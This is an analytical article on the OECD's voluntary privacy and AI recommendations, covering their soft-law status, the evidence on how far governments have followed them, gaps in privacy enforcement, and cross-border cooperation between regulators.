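# Criticisms and limits of the OECD's voluntary approach to privacy and AI data governance

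## What do the OECD's privacy and AI recommendations oblige anyone to do?

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental body of 38 mostly rich democracies that studies economic and social policy and sets international standards. Its 1980 Privacy Guidelines contained the first privacy principles that governments agreed internationally, and its 2019 AI Principles were the first intergovernmental standard on artificial intelligence. Both are Recommendations, which governments make a political commitment to follow but no court or regulator can enforce as such. Lawyers call such rules soft law.

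The question of whether soft law is enough has become more pressing as companies train AI models on text and images copied from the web, much of it about identifiable people. Critics doubt that voluntary principles can restrain that practice. Defenders answer that countries adopt shared principles and definitions into national law, which is binding. The dispute depends partly on evidence and partly on the legal status of the OECD's recommendations.

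### Decisions and Recommendations

Article 5 of the OECD's founding treaty, the *Text of the Convention on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development* (1960), allows the Organisation to take Decisions and make Recommendations. Decisions bind all members unless the Organisation provides otherwise, but only after each member has completed its own constitutional procedures, which may include a vote in parliament. Recommendations never become binding, so a government can accept one without that step. The OECD says a Recommendation carries "an expectation that Adherents will do their best" to implement it. Adherents are the countries, members or not, that have committed to it.

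Article 6 of the OECD Convention sets the same voting rule for decisions and recommendations. Adoption requires the "mutual agreement of all the Members", and each member has one vote, so any member, however small, can block a text by voting against it. A member that abstains does not block the text, which then applies to the other members but not to the abstainer. Members can set aside the mutual agreement rule only for special cases, and only unanimously.

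A government is therefore less reluctant to approve a Recommendation than a Decision, because a yes vote commits it to less, but it can block either one.

### The instruments

Four Recommendations of the OECD Council, the body on which every member sits, matter most here.

- The Privacy Guidelines. The Council adopted them on 23 September 1980, with an explanatory memorandum (OECD (1980)), and revised them on 11 July 2013 in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council concerning Guidelines governing the Protection of Privacy* (2013). The addressees are member countries; the 2013 version also invites non-members to adhere.
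- The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Cross-border Co-operation in the Enforcement of Laws* (2007), of 12 June 2007, on how privacy regulators in different countries should help each other. It too is for member countries, with an invitation to others to take account of it.
- The AI Principles, in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), of 22 May 2019. The Council updated the definition of an AI system in November 2023 and revised the wider text on 3 May 2024. The addressees are members, adhering non-members and "AI actors", meaning those who play an active role in an AI system's life, including the companies that deploy or operate it.
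- The Recommendation on Enhancing Access to and Sharing of Data, of October 2021, for members and adhering non-members. It encourages governments to make data more widely available, with safeguards for privacy and other interests.

The AI Principles probably now have 48 Adherents, though sources differ. The OECD (2024) reported to its Council that there were 46 in December 2023: the 38 members plus Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. An undated OECD overview page gives 47. Saudi Arabia joined in June 2025 as one of ten non-members, according to Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025). Those ten and the 38 members make 48, and the lower figures look like older counts.

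### The eight privacy principles

The core of the Privacy Guidelines is eight principles, whose substance the 2013 revision did not change. Most of them concern the "data controller", the party that decides what personal data to hold and how to use it.

- Collection limitation: there should be limits to collecting personal data, and controllers should obtain it lawfully, fairly and, "where appropriate", with the person's knowledge or consent.
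- Data quality: data should be relevant to its purpose and, as far as the purpose requires, accurate, complete and up to date.
- Purpose specification: controllers should state their purpose no later than the moment of collection, and keep later uses compatible with it.
- Use limitation: controllers should not use or disclose data for other purposes without the person's consent or the authority of law.
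- Security safeguards: controllers should take reasonable precautions against loss, unauthorised access, misuse and disclosure.
- Openness: people should be able to find out readily what personal data exists, what it is mainly for and who controls it.
- Individual participation: people should be able to obtain the data about them, challenge it and, if the challenge succeeds, have it corrected or erased.
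- Accountability: controllers should answer for complying with the measures that put the other principles into effect.

The first principle calls for a person's knowledge or consent only "where appropriate". The 1980 memorandum calls knowledge or consent "as a rule essential", with knowledge as the minimum, but says the qualifier covers situations where, "for practical or policy reasons", neither is necessary. Its examples are criminal investigations and the routine updating of mailing lists, which have little in common, since the first is a matter of public interest and the second of convenience. A government could read the exception narrowly, as a short list of special cases, or broadly enough to excuse any collection where asking people would be a nuisance.

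The limits are just as open. The drafters could not agree on any category of data that everyone regards as sensitive, so they said only that limits should exist. They meant this to prompt lawmakers to end "the indiscriminate collection of personal data", and left each country to work out how. Elsewhere in the memorandum, the OECD experts accepted that members would apply the Guidelines with differing strictness, but warned that this freedom did not allow them to demolish the standards. If someone's old forum posts end up in a training dataset without her knowledge, national law has to settle whether anyone has done wrong, because the principle does not.

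### From Paris to a company

The Guidelines create no OECD body that could hear a person's complaint against a company. For the principles to affect the company, her government must first have passed a privacy law and set up a privacy enforcement authority (a public body with power to investigate or bring proceedings) with money, expertise and usable sanctions. The authority must then decide to act. Even then, the company answers to the national law, not to the OECD text.

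Under paragraph 19 of the OECD Guidelines, as revised in 2013, member countries "should" adopt privacy laws and maintain regulators with adequate resources. This wording is stronger than that of 1980, when the Council recommended only that members "take into account" the principles in their legislation and "endeavour to" adopt suitable laws, but the revision did not change the document's legal status. In 1980, little more than a third of members had privacy laws, and they disagreed about enforcement. Some favoured special supervisory authorities, while others favoured voluntary compliance backed by the ordinary courts.

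Where governments have passed binding laws and given regulators the power to enforce them, the rules can be strict. The best-known example is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed personal data across the European Union since 2018 and which national regulators enforce with fines. If the company is abroad, though, enforcement can also depend on voluntary cooperation between regulators. Under the 2007 Recommendation, a regulator can ask its foreign counterpart for help, but the counterpart may decline if, among other reasons, the request conflicts with its "important interests or priorities". It should explain its refusal but need not do more.

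The AI Principles ask less of governments than the Privacy Guidelines do. Governments should "review and adapt, as appropriate" their policies and regulation, but the OECD Council did not recommend that they pass an AI law, create an AI regulator or provide sanctions. The Council also called on AI actors directly to put the principles into practice according to their roles. For companies this is only an appeal, because they do not vote in the Council or formally adhere to its Recommendations. They can also volunteer reports through the Hiroshima reporting framework, an OECD-run scheme tied to a G7 code of conduct. The AI Principles treat privacy as a value to respect and a risk to manage, and they say AI actors should be able to trace the datasets they use. They add nothing to the Privacy Guidelines on what makes a particular collection of personal data acceptable.

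### The duty to report

The OECD Council "recommends" measures to governments, "invites" non-members and "calls on" AI actors, but it "instructs" only its own committee. The committee must report to the Council periodically on how governments are implementing the Recommendation, which is the only firm duty the texts create at OECD level.

The reporting deadlines are loose. The first report on the 2007 Recommendation was due within three years, and the first on the revised Privacy Guidelines within five, with later reports "as appropriate" in both cases. The five years for the Privacy Guidelines ran from July 2013 to July 2018, but the OECD didn't complete its review until 2021. The next report on the AI Principles is due by May 2029, and after that the committee must report at least once every ten years, which is a long interval for a technology that changes this quickly.

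Working parties of government delegates prepare most of this. The current ones are the Working Party on Data Governance and Privacy and the Working Party on AI Governance. For the 2013 revision, for example, an earlier working party on security and privacy drew up terms of reference and turned to a volunteer group of experts from government, regulators, business, universities and civil society. The group, chaired by Jennifer Stoddart, then Privacy Commissioner of Canada, preferred an update to a fundamental rethink. The parent committee then submitted a proposal, which the Council adopted. Outsiders can contribute to the drafting, but the delegates who review implementation represent the governments under review.

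Member governments do have a treaty obligation to give the reviewers information. In Article 3 of the OECD Convention, they agree to "furnish the Organisation with the information necessary" for its tasks. This does not bind non-member Adherents such as Brazil or Singapore, which are not parties to the Convention. None of the Recommendations attaches any consequence to a poor report.

### The argument over soft law

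Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), describe international rules by how far they oblige, how precise they are, and how far states delegate interpretation and enforcement to a third party. Law is soft when it is weak on one or more of these dimensions. The Privacy Guidelines impose no legal obligation, and no OECD tribunal interprets or enforces them, but their precision varies. The right to see and challenge one's data is fairly specific, while the limit on collection restricts little until a legislature defines it more precisely.

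Abbott and Snidal argue that states often have good reasons to choose soft law, not just when a treaty fails. It is easier to negotiate, intrudes less on sovereignty, and lets governments act while they are still unsure what the right rule is. The AI Principles show how quickly soft law can be adopted. The responsible OECD committee agreed to form an expert group in May 2018, the group met four times, and the OECD Council adopted the Recommendation a year after the process began. In 2023 the Council adopted a new definition of an AI system 23 days after the committee approved it. The Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation, pursued a treaty instead. It set up a committee in September 2019 to study a legal framework for AI, and its convention followed in 2024. *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values*, a survey by the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP),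 describes that convention as the first legally binding AI treaty.

The earlier history of the Privacy Guidelines offers weaker support for the argument that soft law is faster. OECD experts began drafting the Guidelines in 1978, while the Council of Europe was writing what became Convention 108, a data protection treaty that binds the countries that ratify it. The Council of Europe adopted its text on 17 September 1980, six days before the OECD adopted the Guidelines. Soft law saved no drafting time, but it avoided the wait for ratification. The Guidelines applied at once, while Convention 108 entered into force only in 1985.

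The OECD and the Council of Europe kept in close contact while drafting their two texts and tried to avoid needless differences, and the basic principles came out much alike. But the OECD experts noted that the Council of Europe had dealt with exceptions in greater detail because its text would be binding. Drafters have less reason to argue over the limits of a rule that nobody can enforce. The two most common complaints about soft law, that it is vague and that it carries no sanctions, are therefore partly the same complaint.

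A better argument for the OECD's method is that it attracts a wide range of countries. The United States, Japan, Brazil, Egypt and Saudi Arabia all support the AI Principles, though their legal systems and politics differ enough to make a detailed common treaty hard to imagine. Others can then adopt the shared wording. According to the OECD, the European Union, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations all use its definition of an AI system in their laws, frameworks or guidance. A definition is easy to adopt, however, because it commits the adopter to very little by itself.

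When the Guidelines were drafted, some members already saw advantages in a binding convention, and the drafters wrote that their text could be a starting point for one "when the need arises". The OECD has never concluded such a convention on privacy, and critics can fairly ask whether the Guidelines reduced the pressure for one. But binding law did arrive by other routes, and the Council of Europe kept working on AI law after the OECD adopted its AI Principles. Its feasibility study came out some 19 months later. *Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021), an introduction to that study, reports its conclusion that existing rules were inadequate and that "a new legal framework is needed".

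In *Hard vs. Soft Law* (2010), Gregory Shaffer and Mark Pollack argue that hard and soft law can work against each other, although scholars had mostly treated them as alternatives or complements. In their account, powerful states that disagree about who gains from a rule may promote soft law in one forum to weaken hard law in another. The Privacy Guidelines could be used this way because they have always also aimed to keep data flowing freely between countries. Under paragraph 17 of the 2013 version, a member should refrain from restricting transfers to any country that "substantially observes" the Guidelines. The GDPR has a more demanding test for sending data outside the European Union. A government with weaker privacy law can therefore cite the OECD standard, which it helped to write, to argue that Europe is asking too much.

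## How far have governments followed the OECD's privacy and AI recommendations?

Nobody certifies that a country "substantially observes" the Privacy Guidelines. Under the 2013 text, members should publish details of how they observe the Guidelines and encourage comparable measures of privacy policy, but the broadest evidence is a questionnaire that the OECD sent to governments in 2019. The OECD has more data on the AI Principles, but most of it also comes from governments describing what they have done, with OECD staff sorting and counting the answers.

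### The 2021 review of the Privacy Guidelines

The OECD's *Report on the Implementation of the Recommendation of the Council Concerning Guidelines* (2021) went to the Council in March 2021, using a method that government delegates had agreed in November 2018. A questionnaire went to all OECD members and to some non-members that take part in its digital policy committee. Replies came from 28 Adherents and from Brazil, Singapore and Thailand. The reviewers also consulted more than 60 experts from government, business, civil society and universities, and held several roundtables. They ran the enforcement roundtable in November 2019 with the British privacy regulator and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group.

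The findings on uptake were good. Every respondent had privacy legislation and either had a privacy enforcement authority or was setting one up. Most had reformed their laws in line with the 2013 revision, for example by obliging organisations to report data breaches. Twenty-one countries said the Guidelines were a useful standard or reference point for national policy, six did not know, and four said the Guidelines were not their main reference point.

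Those last figures are hard to interpret because "useful" and "not our main one" are compatible answers, so some of the 21 governments that answered "useful" may also rely mainly on another text. Oddly, six governments could not say whether the oldest international privacy standard was useful to them.

Nine of the 37 countries that were OECD members in March 2021 did not reply: Austria, Belgium, the Czech Republic, Greece, Hungary, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. All nine are in the European Union, where the GDPR applies, so they all have a privacy law. Their absence may have made the Guidelines look more influential than they are, though, because governments under the GDPR have the most reason to name it, rather than the Guidelines, as their reference.

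Having privacy legislation is also an easy standard to meet. The United States could truthfully report in 2019 that it had some, even though it had only laws covering particular sectors and laws in some states, with no general federal privacy law. The questionnaire asked governments about laws, institutions and policies, so their answers could not show whether companies and ministries obeyed those laws. Checking that would take audits, complaint records or court cases.

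The OECD's reviews of its other standards are usually favourable too. In an annual update, the OECD (2025) listed the past year's implementation reports on 11 Recommendations, on subjects from pesticides to consumer credit, and concluded that all 11 had been successful. It attributes the "high level of implementation" of its standards to evidence, consensus, toolkits and periodic reviews. Consensus probably helps, if only because governments seldom agree to things they don't intend to do. But if every review is favourable, a favourable review is weak evidence that a Recommendation has succeeded.

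The Council asked for the next report on the Privacy Guidelines in five years, and the OECD scheduled it for 2026. It had apparently not come out by the end of November, when the OECD's page for the 2021 review listed no newer report. A draft may exist, since such reports go to the Council as restricted documents and the 2021 report became public only after the Council declassified it. For now, the latest official survey of how governments follow the Guidelines relies on what they reported in 2019, three years before ChatGPT's release.

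### Two critics of the principles

Jim Harper, writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, judged the Guidelines much more harshly on their thirtieth anniversary in 2010. In 1980, Harper wrote, people felt insecure about their privacy, demand for national privacy laws was rising, and those laws threatened to clash with one another. He concluded that "not much has been solved", since all of this was still true thirty years later.

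Public worry about privacy is a crude measure of whether the OECD's Guidelines worked, although it does measure outcomes, which the OECD's review did not. Computers held far more personal data in 2010 than in 1980, and people might have worried even more without the Guidelines. Public feeling can also worsen after a stronger privacy law is introduced. According to surveys that the OECD cites, the share of people in the European Union who felt they lacked complete control over the information they provide rose from 67% in 2015 to 86% in 2019. The GDPR took effect between those surveys, and few people would conclude that it reduced their control.

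Harper's deeper objection was to applying the same principles to governments and companies. Harper argued that governments have strong incentives to misuse information, while the law and the market already punish companies that do so, and that more rules would raise prices without improving privacy much. Harper later allowed that many of the principles are good practice in some circumstances. Although Harper's criticism can be cited against soft law, Harper did not want binding law for companies either.

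Early statements of fair information practice principles, including the OECD's, combined procedures such as consent and access with limits on what organisations may do with personal data. *The Failure of Fair Information Practice Principles* (2006), by the American law professor Fred Cate, argues that lawmakers in the United States, Europe and elsewhere then narrowed the principles to the procedures. In his view, the resulting laws maximise people's formal control over their data instead of protecting them from harm, which would mean that governments can pass more privacy laws without protecting people better.

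The OECD's reviewers nearly agreed with part of Cate's criticism. They wrote that people who face "arcane and legalistic explanations" and constant requests to click "accept" cannot make a meaningful choice, and that laws must add protections beyond notice and consent. They also pointed out that the Guidelines already limit the purposes and uses of data. Cate's criticism therefore applies more strongly to the national laws than to the OECD text on which they are partly based.

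Defenders of the Guidelines reply that the Guidelines' achievement is their influence. The reviewers say that Adherents repeatedly describe the Guidelines as the bedrock of their national frameworks, and that the Guidelines are widely recognised as the basis of the Privacy Framework of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of economies around the Pacific. The strength of this defence depends on how much of the world's privacy law would exist without the OECD.

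### Separating the OECD's influence from Europe's

The 2019 survey shows why it is hard to credit the OECD Guidelines for countries' privacy laws. Iceland, Lithuania, Norway and Switzerland told the OECD that their current reference points were the GDPR and Convention 108+, the modernised version of the Council of Europe's data protection treaty. The GDPR bound 16 of the 31 respondents when the questionnaire went out, and it requires each of them to have an independent regulator. These 16 countries would have had privacy laws and authorities in 2019 even if the OECD had published nothing on privacy. At least six of them must still have called the Guidelines useful, since only ten of the 31 respondents gave any other answer.

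The dates of national privacy laws offer one way to look for the OECD's effect. Australian legal scholar Graham Greenleaf's latest count, *172 countries with data privacy laws* (2025), starts with Sweden in 1973, seven years before the OECD adopted its privacy Guidelines, and reaches 172 countries by March 2025. An average of 3.3 countries a year joined the list over the whole period, rising to 5.4 a year since 2020. At least 134 of the 172 are outside the OECD, and as of 2021 no non-member had adhered to the Guidelines. Most of the growth has therefore been in countries that never promised to follow them, and the recent acceleration came four decades after the Guidelines were adopted but soon after the GDPR took effect.

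The number of countries with data privacy laws depends on what one counts. Using the directory kept by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey reported 144 in *Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries*, 28 fewer than Greenleaf reported at about the same time. The IAPP's *Notes on the updated Global Privacy Law and DPA Directory* later gave 179 out of 240 jurisdictions. At the rate Greenleaf recorded, too few new laws were passed in that time to explain the rise, so the IAPP probably changed what it counts.

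The wording of a national privacy law is limited evidence that a government followed the OECD, because the OECD's Guidelines overlap with other privacy frameworks. The OECD's definition of personal data, "any information relating to an identified or identifiable individual", closely matches those in the GDPR, Convention 108 and the APEC Framework. The GDPR also includes versions of most of the Guidelines' eight principles, so a legislature that copies it also adopts much of the OECD text. Only provisions found in one but not the other can help show which a law drew on. For example, the GDPR includes a right to data portability, which lets people take their data from one service to another, but the Guidelines do not. A national law that includes this right was probably influenced by Europe.

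Documents that record borrowing from the OECD are better evidence of its influence. The preamble to Australia's Privacy Act of 1988 cites the OECD Recommendation, and many respondents in 2019 said they had originally modelled their laws on the Guidelines. APEC adopted its own privacy framework in 2004 and updated it in 2015 to draw on ideas from the OECD's 2013 revision. The APEC Framework is also voluntary, so people gained enforceable rights only where a government then legislated.

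Europe can also offer continued data flows to countries that adopt laws like the GDPR, while a country that ignores the OECD Guidelines risks no comparable loss. The Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank that tracks the spread of GDPR-style laws, says countries adopt them partly to keep data flowing with Europe and partly because they share its concerns. Albania's law of December 2024, for example, explicitly states that it is aligned with the GDPR.

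The evidence suggests that the Guidelines had the most influence on early privacy laws outside Europe and on the vocabulary regulators share, while the GDPR has driven more of the recent growth in privacy laws. Some governments told the reviewers that they now see the Guidelines as a possible "bridge" between countries with GDPR-style laws and countries without them. That role would be useful, but smaller than being the foundation of the world's privacy law.

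### Counting AI initiatives

The OECD keeps a running database of AI policies for its AI Principles. Twice a year it invites contact points in some 70 jurisdictions to report their policies through a structured survey, covering details such as budget and target groups. In its 2024 report to the Council, the OECD counted 1,020 initiatives in 70 jurisdictions by January of that year, of which the European Union and the Adherents had reported 850. Only a few countries had a national AI strategy in 2017, but by 2024, 41 Adherents had one and three more were developing theirs.

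The OECD concluded that this "wealth of policy initiatives" demonstrated the Adherents' commitment. But a count of initiatives cannot show commitment, because it gives a small research grant the same weight as a statute. The contact points also choose what to report, so a high number may reflect an official's diligence in reporting. Five of the ten Principles are recommendations to governments, such as investing in AI research and preparing workers for change. A government that hopes AI will bring growth would do much of this anyway. The other 170 initiatives came from jurisdictions that had made no commitment to the Principles.

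The database also contains little information about results. The 2024 report describes mechanisms to monitor and evaluate national AI strategies as "still rare", with Canada among the exceptions. *The state of implementation of the OECD AI Principles four years on*, the 2023 report, gives policy examples for each of the ten Principles so that governments can learn from one another. The examples serve that purpose well, but they come from governments that acted and show little about the rest.

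In 2026, governments still lagged in evaluating their digital work, of which AI is only one part. According to Digital Watch's *OECD says governments need stronger delivery capacity for digital transformation*, the OECD found that countries were better at setting strategies than at implementing and monitoring them. Governments often struggled to build their strategies into daily operations and accountability systems.

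### The OECD.AI Index and outside scoring

The OECD introduced a more systematic measure, the OECD.AI Index, in February 2026. Its staff take 28 indicators for each member country, estimate missing values, convert the indicators to a common scale, then weight and combine them (OECD, 2026). This improves on counting initiatives because it allows comparison between countries. It also involves new judgements, since different weights or estimates could change a country's score even if nothing in the country had changed.

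The Index has five components, one for each of the five policy recommendations to governments. None corresponds to the five values-based principles, where respect for privacy appears. A country could therefore score well through research funding, computing infrastructure and training while its companies handled personal data badly. The OECD cautions that the Index is neither a ranking nor an "absolute measure of implementation", and that year-to-year changes need careful reading because the indicators and data may change. The Index so far covers only OECD members, which leaves out non-member Adherents such as Egypt and Saudi Arabia.

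The Center for AI and Digital Policy publishes the main outside assessment, an annual survey that scores countries on AI and democratic values. The Center assesses separately whether a country has endorsed the OECD AI Principles and whether it has implemented them, a distinction that a list of Adherents can obscure. The scorers do not answer to the governments they score, but they are not neutral, because the Center campaigns for stronger AI rules.

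In the 2025 edition, CAIDP credited the OECD with broadening its efforts to implement the Principles, but most of the other 2024 developments it listed came from elsewhere, including the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's treaty. Outside Europe the results were mixed. According to Tech Policy Press' *Key Findings from the Artificial Intelligence and Democracy Values Index*, countries in Latin America, the Middle East, Asia and Africa progressed most notably by completing a readiness assessment under UNESCO's Recommendation on AI ethics. UNESCO's text is also soft law, so this is some evidence that voluntary standards can prompt governments to act. It also means that not every AI policy resembling the OECD's Principles can be attributed to the OECD.

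### From an OECD definition to EU law

The AI Principles have influenced binding law most clearly through their definition of an AI system. Under the OECD's 2023 wording, this is, in essence, a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, defines the term in nearly the same words. The definition helps determine which products the Act covers and therefore which companies must comply.

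Influence probably ran in both directions, with the OECD supplying text for others to copy and adjusting its own text to what they were drafting. The OECD Council adopted the new wording while EU lawmakers were still negotiating the Act. It added "content" to make clear that generative AI was included, and it replaced "real" environments with "physical" ones, partly for "alignment with other international processes". The shared wording is useful to a company that sells in several countries, regardless of who wrote it first.

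The EU drew less on the OECD for the AI Act's duties than for its definition of AI. The Act prohibits some uses of AI, such as social scoring, and regulates high-risk systems heavily. Companies outside the EU must comply if their systems' results affect people inside it. The OECD's AI Principles contain no such prohibitions or risk categories. Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026) write in *What Does AI Success Look Like?* that earlier AI guidelines had limited practical effect because they were non-binding, and that the EU passed the Act in response. They did not test this claim, because they analysed the wording of 13 official documents, not the behaviour of governments or companies. The claim may also need qualifying, because some of the OECD's text now has practical effect through the Act's definition.

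The Council of Europe's AI convention also uses the OECD's definition of an AI system, but Golpayegani and colleagues report that no signatory had ratified the treaty as of March 2026, so it did not yet make the definition binding.

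## Why do enforcement gaps persist, and why is consensus slow to close them?

The Privacy Guidelines leave enforcement to national authorities. According to the OECD's 2021 review, governments answering the 2019 questionnaire most often said that insufficient resources made enforcement difficult. Uncertainty about how to interpret the rules came second.

### Regulators with too little money or power

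It is odd for governments to cite a lack of resources, because they are mostly the ones who could provide them, as the Guidelines recommend. In 20 of 30 countries that answered a related OECD questionnaire, government grants were the regulator's only income. Most regulators helped to draft their budgets but seemed to have little influence over the amount. Governments that cited this obstacle came close to admitting that they had not followed the Recommendation. The OECD could not tell how large the shortage was, because it lacked robust information on how much money regulators had.

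The other common worry was technology, with 87% of respondents naming "catching up with technological developments" as a challenge for their laws. That problem overlaps with enforcement. One country said the resources it needed included technical staff who could understand the new systems.

Regulators' powers also differed widely. The OECD reported that France's authority, the CNIL, could suspend data flows, order a company to erase data, and fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover. Canada's federal Privacy Commissioner could investigate, publish findings and sign compliance agreements with companies, but could not issue orders, and fines were a matter for the Federal Court.

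The French powers come from the GDPR and remain in place. In Canada, a 2022 government bill would have given the Commissioner the power to issue orders, but it died when the prime minister had Parliament prorogued in January 2025.

France and Canada could both say they were following the OECD. In its 2007 Recommendation on cross-border enforcement, the OECD asks governments to ensure that regulators have effective measures to "deter and sanction" violations and to permit corrective action. The Recommendation does not specify whether a regulator must be able to act alone or may have to go to court. More precise wording would have exposed the difference between the two countries, but Canada might not have agreed to it.

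### Cases that cross borders

The 2007 Recommendation quickly led to the Global Privacy Enforcement Network. According to the Benton Institute's *Report on the Implementation of the OECD Recommendation on Cross-border Co-operation*, 11 founding members launched the network in March 2010, and it soon included 22 authorities. Joint casework grew more slowly, and in 2011 the OECD judged that cross-border cooperation was still "more the exception than the rule".

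Cross-border cooperation between regulators seemed to have improved by 2019. Of the 31 countries in the OECD survey, 23 said their regulator had asked a foreign counterpart for help or referred a complaint to one, and only four said theirs had ever declined a request. Australia and Canada, for example, jointly investigated the hacking of about 36 million accounts on a dating service. But almost three quarters of respondents named incompatible legal regimes as a main obstacle. The OECD said it needed more evidence of how the regimes were incompatible.

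Some of that evidence comes from Kastlová's (2026) *Report on international data protection enforcement cooperation*, a study for the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators. Kastlová analysed answers from 18 authorities in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) and in countries whose privacy protection the EU considers adequate. Half reported at most one instance of formal cooperation with an authority in a third country over the past five years. This is compatible with the OECD's finding, because the OECD asked whether cooperation had ever happened, while Kastlová asked how often it happened formally. But it suggests that the OECD's figures made cooperation look more routine than it was, since these authorities work under some of the world's most similar privacy laws.

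National laws limit how privacy authorities can help each other. The French authority can give a foreign regulator investigative help, or share information it holds, only if the foreign ministry has concluded a binding international agreement. The Swiss authority needs a guarantee that the other side would do the same. The Canadian authority can share information only about conduct that would substantially amount to a violation of Canadian law. None of the authorities in Kastlová's survey reported having a binding bilateral agreement. About a third wanted help enforcing decisions against companies outside their territory, which they often have no legal mechanism to do. A company with no office or assets in a country may therefore have little reason to pay a fine from that country's regulator.

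However, law is only part of the explanation. Article 50 of the GDPR says authorities "shall take appropriate steps" to provide international mutual assistance, and it applies directly across the European Economic Area. Yet most of the survey's respondents from that area said they knew of no provision enabling or requiring such cooperation. Kastlová concluded that several authorities were not using the powers they had. By contrast, the British and Canadian regulators jointly investigated the genetic testing company 23andMe in 2024 and 2025 under a non-binding memorandum and terms written for the case. A non-binding agreement was enough because both regulators wanted to cooperate and their national laws allowed it.

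In a September 2023 review of the 2007 Recommendation, the OECD (2023) found the principles still solid but identified gaps in cross-border cooperation. According to Digital Watch's *The OECD Council recommendation on cross-border co-operation in the enforcement of laws*, the review found that regulators' powers and cooperation had improved significantly, but that regulators still had trouble enforcing law outside their own countries and working with regulators of other sectors. The OECD left open whether to revise the Recommendation or add guidance, and does not appear to have revised it since.

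In March 2026 the network published a joint examination of children's privacy on 876 websites and apps, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Global Privacy Enforcement Network adopted report on children's privacy practices*. But its members generally do not use its restricted website to exchange confidential documents from particular investigations, which is the help a regulator pursuing a foreign company needs most.

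### Why governments left the Guidelines alone

In the 2021 review, governments could have responded to these problems by strengthening the Privacy Guidelines, but they "overwhelmingly" said that revision was unnecessary at the time. They preferred more guidance and perhaps changes to the explanatory memorandum that accompanies the 2013 text.

The OECD's definition of personal data covers information about an "identifiable" person, and better analysis keeps expanding what is identifiable. Records that look anonymous today may identify someone once a company combines them with other data. The experts and governments that the OECD consulted recognised this difficulty but concluded that redefining the term was "not an option", because they feared a change would harm interoperability, the ability of different countries' privacy laws to work together so that data can move between them. The existing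 definition closely matches those in the GDPR, Convention 108 and the APEC Framework, and a new one would have broken that match until they were changed too.

The OECD's influence on other texts had therefore made its own text harder to change. This is a drawback of spreading shared definitions through soft law, although companies and regulators would probably be worse off if each country defined personal data for itself.

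The review documents caution and uncertainty more than disagreement. When the questionnaire asked whether the definitions needed changes or additions, nine countries said yes, six said no and 16 did not know. Any member can block a text under the mutual agreement rule, but the review does not record that a minority stopped a revision the majority wanted. A critic may plausibly suspect that governments avoided a revision because they expected a difficult negotiation, since the original talks were contentious. Many Europeans thought the American enthusiasm for free data flows served American companies, while some Americans saw European privacy law as disguised protectionism.

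The OECD later published guidance in *AI, data governance and privacy*, which maps the Privacy Guidelines to the AI Principles and suggests areas where privacy and AI policymakers could work together. Such guidance can explain how existing principles apply to new technology, but it cannot create duties that governments have not agreed to.

### From "unlimited" to "trusted" government access

Members disagreed more visibly over governments' own use of data. The Privacy Guidelines allow exceptions for national security and law enforcement, so they restrain police and intelligence agencies very little. In November 2019 Japan proposed that the OECD study "unlimited" government access to personal data held by companies, arguing that such access threatens privacy and makes companies reluctant to send data to the countries concerned. The EU's highest court added to the pressure in July 2020, when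 it struck down the main arrangement for transferring data to the United States, largely because of American surveillance. It had struck down the previous arrangement in 2015.

The OECD first commissioned a study of transparency reports, in which companies publish figures on government requests for data. The reports of 20 internet companies were too inconsistent to show how much data governments were obtaining or why. OECD staff then surveyed governments, and the 17 that replied described many of the same safeguards, including a basis in law, independent oversight and a way for people to seek redress in court.

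By October 2020 delegates agreed that the problem was urgent and that the OECD was a good place to deal with it, but they disagreed about how to describe the problem. Some proposed replacing "unlimited" access with "trusted" access, which would emphasise what the members did well. Some countries also wanted to address government access to data beyond what companies held.

The more serious difficulty was deciding who should negotiate. Many countries worried that the Working Party on Data Governance and Privacy had no experts from security and police agencies, and the subject went beyond its mandate. The delegates passed it to their parent committee, which agreed to set up a drafting group that included such experts. This delayed the work but was probably necessary, because privacy officials can hardly make commitments on behalf of intelligence agencies that aren't part of the negotiations.

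The result was a declaration in December 2022. Silicon Republic's *OECD agrees on rules to safeguard privacy when data is being shared* reported that all 38 OECD members and the European Union agreed to it, and that other countries may join. It came roughly three years after Japan's proposal, about three times as long as the AI Principles took. Delegates had suggested a Recommendation as one possible form, but the governments chose a declaration, which usually sets out general principles or long-term goals.

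The principles cover matters such as the legal framework for access and the approval of requests. According to IT Brief Australia, they "reflect commonalities drawn from OECD members' existing laws and practices". If so, a government could sign without changing its own practices. The Declaration also covers only data held by private companies, so interception that bypasses companies appears to fall outside it. It is mainly useful as a shared statement of what members regard as legitimate, because companies and courts can compare a government's conduct with it.

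### AI due diligence and the United States

In 2026 the OECD published *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, which advises companies on how to find, prevent and remedy harm connected with AI. It applies the OECD's six-step due diligence method to three groups: suppliers of inputs such as data, hardware and finance; developers and deployers of AI; and companies that use AI.

OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups that campaigns on the OECD's standards for companies, spent two years lobbying for strong guidance and was disappointed with the result. It says the guidance does not list or illustrate the wide range of harms AI can do to human rights, workers, competition and the environment. It also objects that the guidance does not single out governments as users of AI, including repressive ones that may misuse it. It still recommends using the guidance, because it gives practical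 steps that many laws and standards lack and stresses consultation with the people affected.

Member governments may have removed the list of harms to reach agreement, but OECD Watch's published assessment names no government that objected to a list. Drafters can also leave out a list because they fear companies will treat it as complete. The omission is therefore weak evidence that a government vetoed the list, though it matters to companies that want to know which risks to examine.

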